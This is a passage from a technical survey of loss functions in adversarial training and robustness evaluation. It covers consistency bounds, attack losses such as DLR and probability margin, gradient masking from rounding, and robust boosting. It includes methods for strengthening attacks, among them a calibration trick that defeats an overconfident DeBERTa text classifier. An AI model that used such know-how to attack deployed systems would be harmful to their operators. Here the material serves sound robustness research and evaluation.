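In the two-Gaussian example, no positive α works at any budget, because attacked inputs near zero always have an η close to ½. η lies between 0.45 and 0.55 for 14% of attacked inputs at a budget of 0.5, and for more than 95% at a budget of 0.95. Frank's third bound covers such cases by accounting for how much probability lies near η = ½, and it holds whenever the best classifier is unique. It is mainly a proof that some rate exists, because at a budget of 0.5 the excess exponential loss would have to fall to about 10⁻⁸ before the bound limited excess robust error to one half. Frank suspects that one of the bound's constants is an artefact of the proof, so actual training may do much better than the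 bound implies.

### Restricted models and more than two classes

All the consistency theorems so far allow the classifier to be any function. Real training searches a fixed class of models, H, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given design. A loss is H-consistent if driving it to its minimum within H also drives the error to its minimum within H. H-consistency can be more useful than consistency over all functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, describes experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were only H-consistent did significantly better than a loss that was consistent over all functions.

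Zhong's H-consistency bounds also apply before training reaches the limit. They have the form

excess error + gap ≤ Γ(excess loss + gap of the loss)

where "excess" is relative to the best model in the class and Γ is an increasing function. The gap measures how much better one could do by picking a different model from the class for each input instead of one model for all of them. If the gap of the loss is large, the bound stays large even when the excess loss is zero. The gap vanishes without an attack when the class contains every function. For restricted classes it can be positive, which is why calibration alone does not guarantee consistency there.

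For adversarial training, Zhong proves that convex losses and the sigmoid without a shift have no non-trivial bound of this kind, under mild assumptions that most common model classes meet. Restricting the classifier to a realistic class therefore does not by itself give convex losses such a bound. The ramp loss does have one, with explicit versions for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. Massart's noise condition again improves the guarantees. Zhong also builds smooth adversarial versions of the comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy.

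Zhong also shows that in ordinary binary classification, the guarantees for smooth margin losses all scale with the square root of the excess loss when it is near zero. If the exponential loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, for example, the general guarantee is an excess error of at most about 0.014. For the hinge loss, which has a corner, the bound is 0.0001. Smooth losses therefore have a weaker worst-case guarantee even without an attacker, but most of this disadvantage disappears when the probability of each label stays well away from one half.

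With more than two classes, the theory has concentrated on the related question of how low the worst-case loss can go. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives a lower bound for a wide range of convex losses, including cross-entropy. The bound holds for every possible classifier, so a network whose worst-case loss is close to it can improve only slightly on the same data. For a finite dataset, computing the bound is a finite-dimensional convex problem. The constraints come from groups of examples, each from a different class, that the attacker can bring close together.

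Consider three equally common classes, each with one example, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, the lowest possible average cross-entropy is:

- 0 for a budget below 0.5, because the attacker cannot make any two examples coincide;
- ln 2, or 0.69, for a budget from 0.5 up to about 0.577, because any two examples can meet halfway but all three cannot meet;
- ln 3, or 1.10, for larger budgets, because all three can meet at the centre of the triangle.

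Considering only pairs of classes takes less computation, but in the last case it gives a lower bound of 0.69, which is valid but below the sharp value of 1.10. Bounds based on the 0-1 loss are also weaker. In the last two cases, the best classifier gives the wrong classes a total probability of 1/2 and 2/3, which are valid lower bounds on cross-entropy but well below the sharp values of 0.69 and 1.10.

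Such a bound separates the loss that training could still remove from the loss that the attacker makes unavoidable. It does not prove consistency, because a classifier with nearly the lowest possible cross-entropy might still make avoidable robust errors.

### The price of a consistent loss

The standard objection to the consistent losses is that none of them is convex. Every theorem about consistency assumes a sequence of classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum, but training may never produce one. With a ramp or a shifted sigmoid, gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum even for a linear model, as it can at w = 0 in the four-point example. Meunier and colleagues rule out convex losses as consistent surrogates but accept that convexity makes optimisation faster.

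The shifted sigmoid shows how the two aims conflict. A larger shift τ improves the guarantee but flattens the loss where the classifier is undecided:

| Shift τ | K without any noise condition | Downward slope at a score margin of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.05 |

The ramp loss is even harder to train with, because it gives no weight to examples that the attacker can already flip. These may be most of the data at the start of training with a large attack budget.

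The objection is weaker for deep networks, because their objective is not convex under any loss. Flat regions are still a problem, though, and cross-entropy has none on examples that the model misclassifies under attack. Cross-entropy's inconsistency matters most when the budget is large enough to make the classes nearly equally likely for many attacked inputs. If the classes stay well separated under attack, K is small for cross-entropy as well, and consistency is little reason to accept a loss that is harder to optimise.

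## The loss used to find attacks, and false signs of robustness

The consistency theorems assume an attacker who always finds the worst change within the budget. A real attack searches for that change by increasing some loss, which may differ from the loss the learner minimises. The attacker's loss determines which altered examples the classifier learns from during training, and affects how robust the classifier appears during testing.

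### Two classes and three

With two classes, the earlier result for linear classifiers extends to any classifier, including a deep network. For any loss that strictly decreases as the score margin grows, the worst change within the budget is the one that makes the margin smallest. The exponential, logistic and shifted sigmoid losses therefore have the same worst-case point.

The three losses can differ only in the search for an attack. The gradient of φ with respect to the input is φ′(m) times the gradient of the margin m, so wherever it is nonzero, its direction is the same for all three losses and only its length differs. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic it would pass through the same points under all three losses as long as their gradients are nonzero. On a computer, however, a very short gradient can round to zero. The gradient of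 the hinge loss is exactly zero above a margin of 1, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow.

With three classes, the choice of loss can change the answer even if the search is perfect. Suppose an attacker can reach two altered versions of an image, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Image | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
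|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | right |
| Change A | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.02 | right |
| Change B | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.80 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that fails when another would have succeeded. With K classes, a cross-entropy below ln 2 guarantees a correct prediction and one above ln K guarantees a mistake. Between those values, which are 0.69 and 6.91 for a thousand classes, the prediction can be right or wrong.

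### Why an upper bound suits only the learner

The three-class example adapts one from Robey and colleagues, who trace the problem to the fact that cross-entropy, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Minimizing cross-entropy in training therefore lowers a bound on the error, but an attacker who maximizes it raises only the bound, and the error may stay at zero.

Training on such attacks can guarantee robustness, so their conclusion that it carries no guarantee is too strong. If an attack finds the true maximum of cross-entropy within the budget and that maximum is below ln 2, the classifier is right everywhere within the budget. The guarantee doesn't hold when the maximum is higher or the attack fails to find it, and both are common in practice.

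The attacker can avoid the bound by working with the scores directly. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises z_j − z_y, the score of class j minus that of the correct class y, over all changes within the budget. If the largest of these maxima is positive, the change that achieves it fools the classifier. Otherwise, leaving aside exact ties, no change within the budget fools it. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier, not only linear ones, but the proof requires the true maxima, which gradient search on a deep network may miss.

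Their training method gives each player its own objective, which makes the game non-zero-sum. At each step, an attack called BETA (for "best targeted attack") searches once per wrong class for a change that raises z_j − z_y. It keeps the change with the largest difference, and the learner then lowers the cross-entropy on that altered image. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and tested it with five attacks. The robust accuracies below are the lowest under any of the five:

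| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The clearest difference is in robust overfitting, which lowers robust accuracy by about four points by the end of plain adversarial training but by almost nothing in BETA training. With early stopping, BETA's advantage at ten steps is only 0.7 points. Robey and colleagues credit the new formulation for the lack of overfitting, but BETA also runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, and these figures do not separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the new loss.

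### When the gradient rounds to zero

A training loss can also make a classifier look robust by producing scores that defeat the attacker's arithmetic. Consider two classes whose scores (often called logits) differ by 20 in favour of the correct one. The wrong class has a probability of 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + p_w·∇z_w

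where y is the correct class and w the wrong one. In exact arithmetic, both coefficients have a size of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, has a spacing of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ just below 1. The probability p_y therefore rounds to exactly 1, the loss to 0 and the first coefficient to 0. This happens at any gap above about 16.6.

The second coefficient stays nonzero, because single precision can store very small numbers as long as the computation does not subtract them from 1. The gradient still includes the term for raising the wrong class's score, but not the term for lowering the correct class's score. If the classifier has a single score and the software computes the gradient as (p − 1)·∇f, the whole gradient is zero at a gap of 20. With softmax, the remaining coefficient also becomes zero at a gap between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles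 tiny numbers. PGD then leaves the image at its random starting point.

An attack on the exponential loss would not have this problem at a gap of 20. The slope of the loss is e^(−m), which is computed without subtracting from 1, so the gradient is tiny but keeps the right direction.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the rounding error in single precision by 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When the gap between the top two scores is 20, that is up to 58 times the coefficient it affects. An earlier remedy, MIFPE, divides all the scores by this gap before computing cross-entropy. By the same formula, this reduces the relative error to about nine parts in a million. Yu and colleagues replace the resulting gap of 1 with an optimised value. With two classes the optimum is about 1.28, but this lowers the error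 bound by only 3%, so rescaling to a gap of 1 already gives nearly all of the benefit.

The effect can be large. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, a network from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, 79.67% under a strong attack that maximized cross-entropy, and 40.22% under AutoAttack. The gradient of cross-entropy was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

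Exponential-type losses make this condition more likely. Training with them keeps increasing the scores even after every training example is correctly classified, as Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

Very small scores are a problem too. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined a network by Jin and Rinard whose highest class probability never reached 0.51. The loss hardly changed from one attack step to the next, and the network kept 52.3% accuracy under an attack that used cross-entropy. Rescaling the scores reduced this to 18.3%. Accuracy fell to 7.5% when the attack replaced cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the probabilities and the label, and added random noise to the scores to try more of the wrong classes.

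### Losses designed for attacking

Several attack losses avoid some or all of these problems. The table gives their values for a correctly classified image with scores (30, 10, 5), and again after dividing the scores by 10:

| Attack loss | Formula | Scores (30, 10, 5) | Scores (3, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | 0.000000002 | 0.20 |
| Carlini-Wagner | highest wrong score − z_y | −20 | −2 |
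| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | the same, divided by (highest score − third highest) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probability margin | highest wrong probability − p_y | −1.00 | −0.71 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss is the score margin with its sign reversed. It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, and it avoids the softmax. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the scale-invariant DLR loss. DLR needs at least three classes, and the version aimed at a chosen wrong class needs at least four, so neither works for a two-class model.

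AutoAttack combines four attacks. One increases cross-entropy, and another uses DLR to target nine wrong classes in turn. Both set their step size automatically, starting at twice the budget and halving it when progress stalls. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, so rounding in the gradient cannot affect it.

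Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomised components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The remaining model differed by 0.03 points. These reductions came from better step sizes and more targets as well as better losses. With the search method held fixed, average robust accuracy over the 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks was 54.0% when the attack used cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR.

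None of the three attack losses cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR is best for every model. Schwinn and colleagues tested 19 networks, and cross-entropy found more adversarial examples than either of the other two on four of them. Their own loss, with rescaling and noise, did better than all three on every network, usually by less than one point.

More recent work has concentrated on the probability margin. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the probability of the correct class and one that raises that of the strongest wrong class. On 29 leading adversarially trained models, PGD on this loss found robust accuracies 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of the three older losses. The gain was largest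 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and so leaves the most room for cross-entropy to rise without causing a mistake. But the probability margin is not scale-invariant, and it saturates as cross-entropy does when the gap between scores is large, so its success on models with ordinary scores doesn't show that it is reliable for a model trained with an unusual loss.

Xie and colleagues' full attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models, and on CIFAR-10 it took 3% of the time. When combined with a targeted version of AutoAttack's own search, it gave lower accuracies than AutoAttack on every model, by at most 0.15 points. BETA, used to test nine leading CIFAR-10 models, came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack. So for well-studied models trained with standard losses, the remaining corrections to measured accuracy are usually tenths of a point. The corrections of 30 points or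 more were for defences that had disrupted the attacks used to test them.

### Alternative losses whose gains shrank

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing cross-entropy with a Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. This loss assigns each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and penalises an image's distance from the point for its class. The network predicts the class whose point is nearest to the image. According to the paper, the loss significantly improved robustness "even under strong adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed for that specific defence.

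Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the tests had been adaptive. The original evaluation had treated the negative distances as class scores and attacked their cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that large, the softmax gradient is zero in single precision. Dividing the scores by a constant cut accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Because the division changes no predictions, they took the drop as a sign that the original attack had been failing. They concluded that a proper attack needed a loss based on the distances to the class points.

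The models Croce and Hein tested include two CIFAR-10 models by Pang and colleagues that appear to come from the same work. The first model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%, although an attack using only the cross-entropy loss left it at 89.48%. The second model's fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, slightly below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model under the same test.

The same failure can affect text classifiers, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One attack, Textfooler, replaces words and uses the resulting changes in the class probabilities to guide its search. These changes give little guidance when the predicted class always has a probability close to 1, so the attack can fail even though it uses no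 gradients. The attacker can fix this by dividing the class scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities fit a validation set. The attacker then runs the search on this calibrated copy and tries the resulting texts on the original model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under Textfooler | Under Textfooler with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | not tested |
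| The same model with its scores scaled up | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| Danskin descent direction training | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

The second row is the clearest demonstration, because its model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the last three rows, the overconfidence came from a training step that normalises the gradients, not from the loss formula, so a developer could produce the effect by accident. Calibration removed almost all of the apparent gain in each case.

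One change to the loss still improved robustness after calibration. Raina and colleagues divided the scores by 200 during training, which forces the network to spread its raw scores further apart. Combined with normalised gradients, this raised accuracy under the Textfooler attack from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

The case of Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, is less settled. They replaced cross-entropy with squared error in ordinary training. In a second variant, they also gave each class a random codeword of 128 numbers and predicted the class with the nearest codeword. (Neither variant used adversarial training, so the results are not evidence about combining it with the square loss.) On CIFAR-10, accuracy under untargeted attacks was:

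| Training | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Squared error | 60.8% | 3.9% |
| Squared error with codewords | 83.9% | 58.5% |

The PGD figures are suspicious because the budget of 0.1, about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, is three times the budget at which adversarially trained networks of the period kept about half their accuracy. Most of the squared-error result comes from the loss that PGD attacked, the squared error of the softmax probabilities, whose gradient contains two factors that shrink as the network becomes confident. The Carlini-Wagner attack (second column) used the raw scores instead and removed almost all of the gain.

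For the codeword model, Saito and Roy wrote their own version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, using distances to the codewords. This raised the attack's success at forcing a randomly chosen class from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The attack always succeeded against the cross-entropy model, and they took the difference as evidence that the codeword model was more robust. But this attack penalises large changes without forbidding them. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the image with any picture that the model already assigns to the target class, so a perfect search would almost always succeed. The failures are therefore mostly due to a weak search, which makes the codeword claim much weaker than it first appeared. Neither Croce and Hein nor Tramèr and colleagues tested these models, so the claim has not had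 a decisive test at a fixed budget.

### What a new loss has to survive

Tramèr and colleagues broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. When a defence changes the training loss, their first hypothesis is always that the standard cross-entropy attack no longer suits the model. They also require an attack loss to be "consistent", by which they mean that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. (This differs from the statistical consistency of a training loss.) Cross-entropy fails that requirement with three or more classes. A credible evaluation of a new loss would include these steps:

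- Rescale the class scores over a wide range and repeat the attack at each scale. No prediction changes, so if robust accuracy does, the attack was failing at some of the scales. Hitaj and colleagues exposed the reweighting method GAIRAT in much the same way.
- Attack the rule that the model actually uses to classify, such as the distance to a codeword, with a loss that is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Run this attack separately against each wrong class.
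- Run AutoAttack as well. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the defence.
- Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If many images survive a budget large enough to turn one class into another, the search is at fault.
- Train a comparison model with ordinary adversarial training, using the same network, budget and number of attack steps, and report both models at their best checkpoint and at the end.

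Many published defences would have failed the last step. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model and 24 other CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and 15 of the 24 were less robust than the 2017 model. For seven of those 15, the original papers had reported a higher robust accuracy than the 47.04% reported for the 2017 model.

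## Exponential loss and its single-term rivals in experiments

Most experiments on robust networks use cross-entropy, so boosted decision trees are the best place to study the exponential loss itself. Robustness is also easier to measure in trees than in deep networks, because an algorithm can compute or bound the worst attack without following a gradient.

### Boosting against the worst case

Boosting builds a classifier by adding up many small decision trees, one per round. The simplest tree, called a stump, makes a single split. It gives one score if a feature is below a threshold and another if it is at or above it. If F is the sum of the trees so far and f is the next tree, the exponential loss factorises:

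exp(−y(F(x) + f(x))) = exp(−yF(x)) · exp(−yf(x))

The first factor is fixed when the round begins, so it acts as a weight on the example. An example with a score margin of −1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a margin of 1.

In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) trained boosted ensembles of stumps and trees on the worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ attack. For stumps, they computed the worst case exactly. Each stump depends on one feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature independently, so the problem splits into one search per feature. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds within the attacker's reach, adds up the stumps' scores between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, and keeps the total that is worst for the correct label. Adding these totals across features gives the worst-case score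 margin.

Suppose an image has the label +1, one of its pixels has the value 0.5, and the budget is 0.3. One stump gives +0.5 if the pixel is at least 0.4 and −0.5 otherwise. Another gives +0.5 if the same pixel is below 0.6 and −0.5 otherwise. A third stump, on a different pixel, gives +0.4 whatever the attacker does. The clean margin is 1.4. The attacker can make either of the first two stumps wrong but not both, because no value is both below 0.4 and at least 0.6. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.4, so no attack within the budget can cause the image to be misclassified.

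Deeper trees combine several features, and finding the exact worst case for a sum of them is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree separately, and add up the results. A single attack may not be able to reach all of these leaves at once. In the example, treating the stumps separately gives a margin of −0.6, too low to prove that the image is safe. But the sum is never higher than the true worst-case margin, so training on it lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

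The worst-case margin also replaces the clean margin in the weights for the next tree. As in a deep network, the attack lowers some margins more than others, so it changes each example's share of the weight.

The table gives robust test errors for trees with up to four levels of splits, with clean test errors in brackets. All features lie between 0 and 1. The adversarial training column shows results for boosting on an equal mix of clean examples and examples altered by a random-search attack.

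| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary boosting | Adversarial training | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0% (0.7%) | 27.0% (0.0%) | 6.6% (0.7%) |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2% (22.7%) | 46.8% (26.6%) | 35.7% (27.3%) |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 89.6% (0.4%) | 15.1% (2.3%) | 3.8% (0.7%) |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 99.8% (1.7%) | 14.1% (5.5%) | 8.0% (3.6%) |
| Speed-limit signs 30 and 70, 8/255 | 31.4% (14.2%) | 26.7% (16.2%) | 20.9% (13.8%) |

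The split thresholds explain much of the improvement on the handwritten digits. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary boosting often splits very close to those values, so a tiny change can move a pixel across the threshold. Robust boosting places almost all its splits between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel with value 0 or 1 across the threshold.

Using the bound instead of the exact worst case does little harm in practice. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained stumps to tell 2s from 6s, the robust error was 9.2% with the exact worst case and 9.1% with the bound. For trees on all ten digits at a budget of 0.3, the exact robust error was 12.5% and the bound was 15.8%. The exact figure took 5.5 days to compute, and the bound took 4.6 seconds.

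### What boosting shows about the loss

All the models in the table use the exponential loss, so the differences between them come from how training handles the attack. The experiments show that the exponential loss can produce robust classifiers when training computes the worst case exactly or bounds it tightly, but not that another loss would have done worse.

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with an earlier robust method by Chen and colleagues, which uses a different loss. Their own trees had lower robust error on all eight two-class datasets, for example 6.6% against 13.1% on the breast-cancer data. But the earlier method also approximates the attack without a guarantee, which alone could explain the gap. With stumps, the earlier method had slightly lower robust error on the diabetes data, 30.5% against 31.8%.

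The training set-up also kept scores out of the range where the exponential loss differs most from its rivals. If every example on one side of a split has the same label, the best leaf score under the exponential loss is infinite. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore limited leaf scores to between −1 and 1, and found that this also regularised the model. For the breast-cancer and traffic-sign data, they multiplied each new tree by 0.01 and used at most 150 trees, so total scores stayed between −1.5 and 1.5. Within that range, one example can outweigh another by a factor of at most 20 under the exponential loss and 4.5 under the logistic loss.

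Their algorithm works for any convex loss that decreases strictly with the score margin, including the logistic loss. Replacing the exponential loss would therefore be a small change to the method, though the leaf scores would then need a numerical search instead of a formula.

### From sum-exponential loss to mean absolute error

For networks with several classes, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, study a family that connects the exponential loss to cross-entropy and beyond. They call its members comp-sum losses. Each one starts from the same sum over the wrong classes,

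u = Σ e^(z_j − z_y)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. The loss is then

((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1) / (1 − τ)

or ln(1 + u) when τ = 1. At τ = 0 the loss is u itself, the sum-exponential loss, which for two classes is the exponential loss of the score difference. At τ = 1 it is cross-entropy. Values between 1 and 2 give generalised cross-entropy, and τ = 2 gives the mean absolute error, 1 − p, where p is the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class.

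Since 1 + u equals 1/p, the size of the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is (1 − p)·p^(τ−1). The first three number columns below show this gradient size for a badly misclassified image, an uncertain one and a well-classified one. The last two show Mao and colleagues' test accuracies for a ResNet-34 trained and tested without attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

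| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.99 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential, τ = 0 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 87.37% | 57.87% |
| τ = 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 90.28% | 65.52% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, τ = 1.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 92.03% | 69.87% |
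| Mean absolute error, τ = 2 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 90.35% | 8.99% |

All five losses treat well-classified images almost identically, because each shrinks in proportion to u when u is small. Changing τ affects only how much weight training gives to images that the network misclassifies. These results therefore concern only the loss on misclassified images and don't count against the exponential tail, which cross-entropy shares.

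Cross-entropy did best on both datasets, and the sum-exponential loss trailed it by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Mao and colleagues attribute the ranking to their H-consistency bounds. Differences in pull are a simpler possible explanation for the results of the sum-exponential loss and the mean absolute error. Under the sum-exponential loss, a few badly misclassified images can dominate a training step. Under the mean absolute error, an untrained network with a hundred classes has p near 0.01 for every image, so the pull is a hundredth of cross-entropy's and learning barely starts. Mao and colleagues also report that this loss is hard to optimise. They chose the learning rate for each loss from only three values, so finer tuning might narrow some of the gaps.

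Their adversarial experiments have a different design. The training loss is a comp-sum loss on the clean image plus a penalty on how far an attack can move the gaps between class scores. They set τ to 0.4 and compared this method with TRADES, using the same networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 8:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy, comp-sum method | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, comp-sum method |
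|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.16% | 57.05% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.33% | 84.50% | 55.19% | 55.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.56% | 63.10% | 29.93% | 31.05% |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet-34-20 | 93.03% | 93.98% | 57.84% | 58.13% |

The gains are consistent, but they cannot be attributed to τ, because the penalty also differs from the one in TRADES. Mao and colleagues report that other common values, including τ = 1, gave similar results. This hints that the pull on misclassified images matters less once a separate term handles the attack. They give no adversarial scores for the sum-exponential loss, and the experiments listed in Zhong's later thesis include none either.

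### Square loss and the distance to the boundary

The square loss is lowest at a finite score, 1 or −1, so it differs from the comp-sum family on examples the classifier already gets right.

A finite target can protect the input margin. If a classifier gives every training example a score of exactly 1 or −1, and its score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 1/L from every example. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for very wide networks with one hidden layer, when the weights stay close enough to their starting values that training behaves like a linear method. If a positive distance separates the two classes, the boundary stays at least a distance C from both, where C does not depend on the number of examples. The probability that this holds approaches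 one as the amount of data and the network's width grow.

The theorem does not specify the size of C, so it guarantees no particular attack budget. It is also weaker for ℓ∞ attacks than the paper suggests, because Hu and colleagues' remark on this case puts a factor of √d, where d is the input dimension, on the wrong side. The ℓ2 result guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only C/√d, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

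The earlier *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that small two-layer networks had consistently poorer margins when trained with cross-entropy than with squared error. This need not conflict with the theorem that linear classifiers trained with exponential-type losses converge to the maximum-margin boundary, because they converge only logarithmically.

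On real images, the square loss's advantage after ordinary training mostly disappears under a stronger attack. Hu and colleagues trained a WideResNet with each loss on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 2. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 1.0% for cross-entropy and 37.5% for the square loss. Under AutoAttack, it was 0.3% and 5.4%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for most of the images that the square-loss network still classified correctly. At a budget of 8, both networks scored zero under AutoAttack.

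The square loss did better when Hu and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained with seven attack steps, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.88% to 44.76%, while clean accuracy stayed at 84.5%. With three steps, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.08% to 40.46%. However, the training attack changed along with the loss. An attack can raise the square loss of a correctly classified image by making all its scores larger, without changing the prediction, so Hu and colleagues attacked the angle between the network's output and the code for the correct class instead.

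Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, studied the loss separately from other parts of the training recipe. Liu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and tested two square losses. The first measures the distance between the softmax probabilities and the label. It is bounded, so its gradient shrinks on images that the network confidently misclassifies. The second, the rescaled square loss, uses the raw scores and pushes the correct class's score towards a chosen positive number and all the others towards zero.

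The results below are accuracies under AutoAttack. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy during training. Random erasing blanks out part of each training image.

| Training loss | Best | Final | Best, with random erasing | Final, with random erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.88% | 41.07% | 47.55% | 45.52% |
| Square loss on probabilities | 48.43% | 44.73% | 49.75% | 47.39% |
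| Rescaled square loss | 45.49% | 41.97% | 46.04% | 44.82% |

The square loss on probabilities beats cross-entropy by only half a point at the best checkpoint, but by 3.7 points at the end of training, because its accuracy has fallen less. Hu and colleagues' scores of 41.88% and 44.76% are close to Liu's final scores for the same two kinds of loss. Much of their three-point gain may therefore come from reduced overfitting, which early stopping would also have achieved.

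The learning-rate schedule can reverse the ranking of the losses, so comparing them under one fixed schedule can be as misleading as comparing them under a weak attack. The rescaled square loss scored lowest at the best checkpoint under the standard schedule, where Liu had to cut its starting rate from 0.1 to 0.001 to keep the gradients from exploding. Under a schedule that raises the rate gradually and then lowers it, the final scores were 45.19% for cross-entropy, 48.04% for the square loss on probabilities and 48.59% for the rescaled version. When stronger image augmentations were added, cross-entropy reached 50.66% at its best and 50.00% at the end, while the rescaled loss reached 51.54% at both points.

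Liu also varied the training budget from 1 to 20 and tested every network with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8. The rescaled square loss gave higher robust accuracy than cross-entropy at every training budget, with slightly lower clean accuracy. But Hu and colleagues' results show that accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence that a square loss improves robustness.

### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

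Liu's losses differ more at the end of training than at their best, mainly because of robust overfitting, the late fall in test accuracy under attack. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the wider gap between training and test robustness as a persistent challenge.

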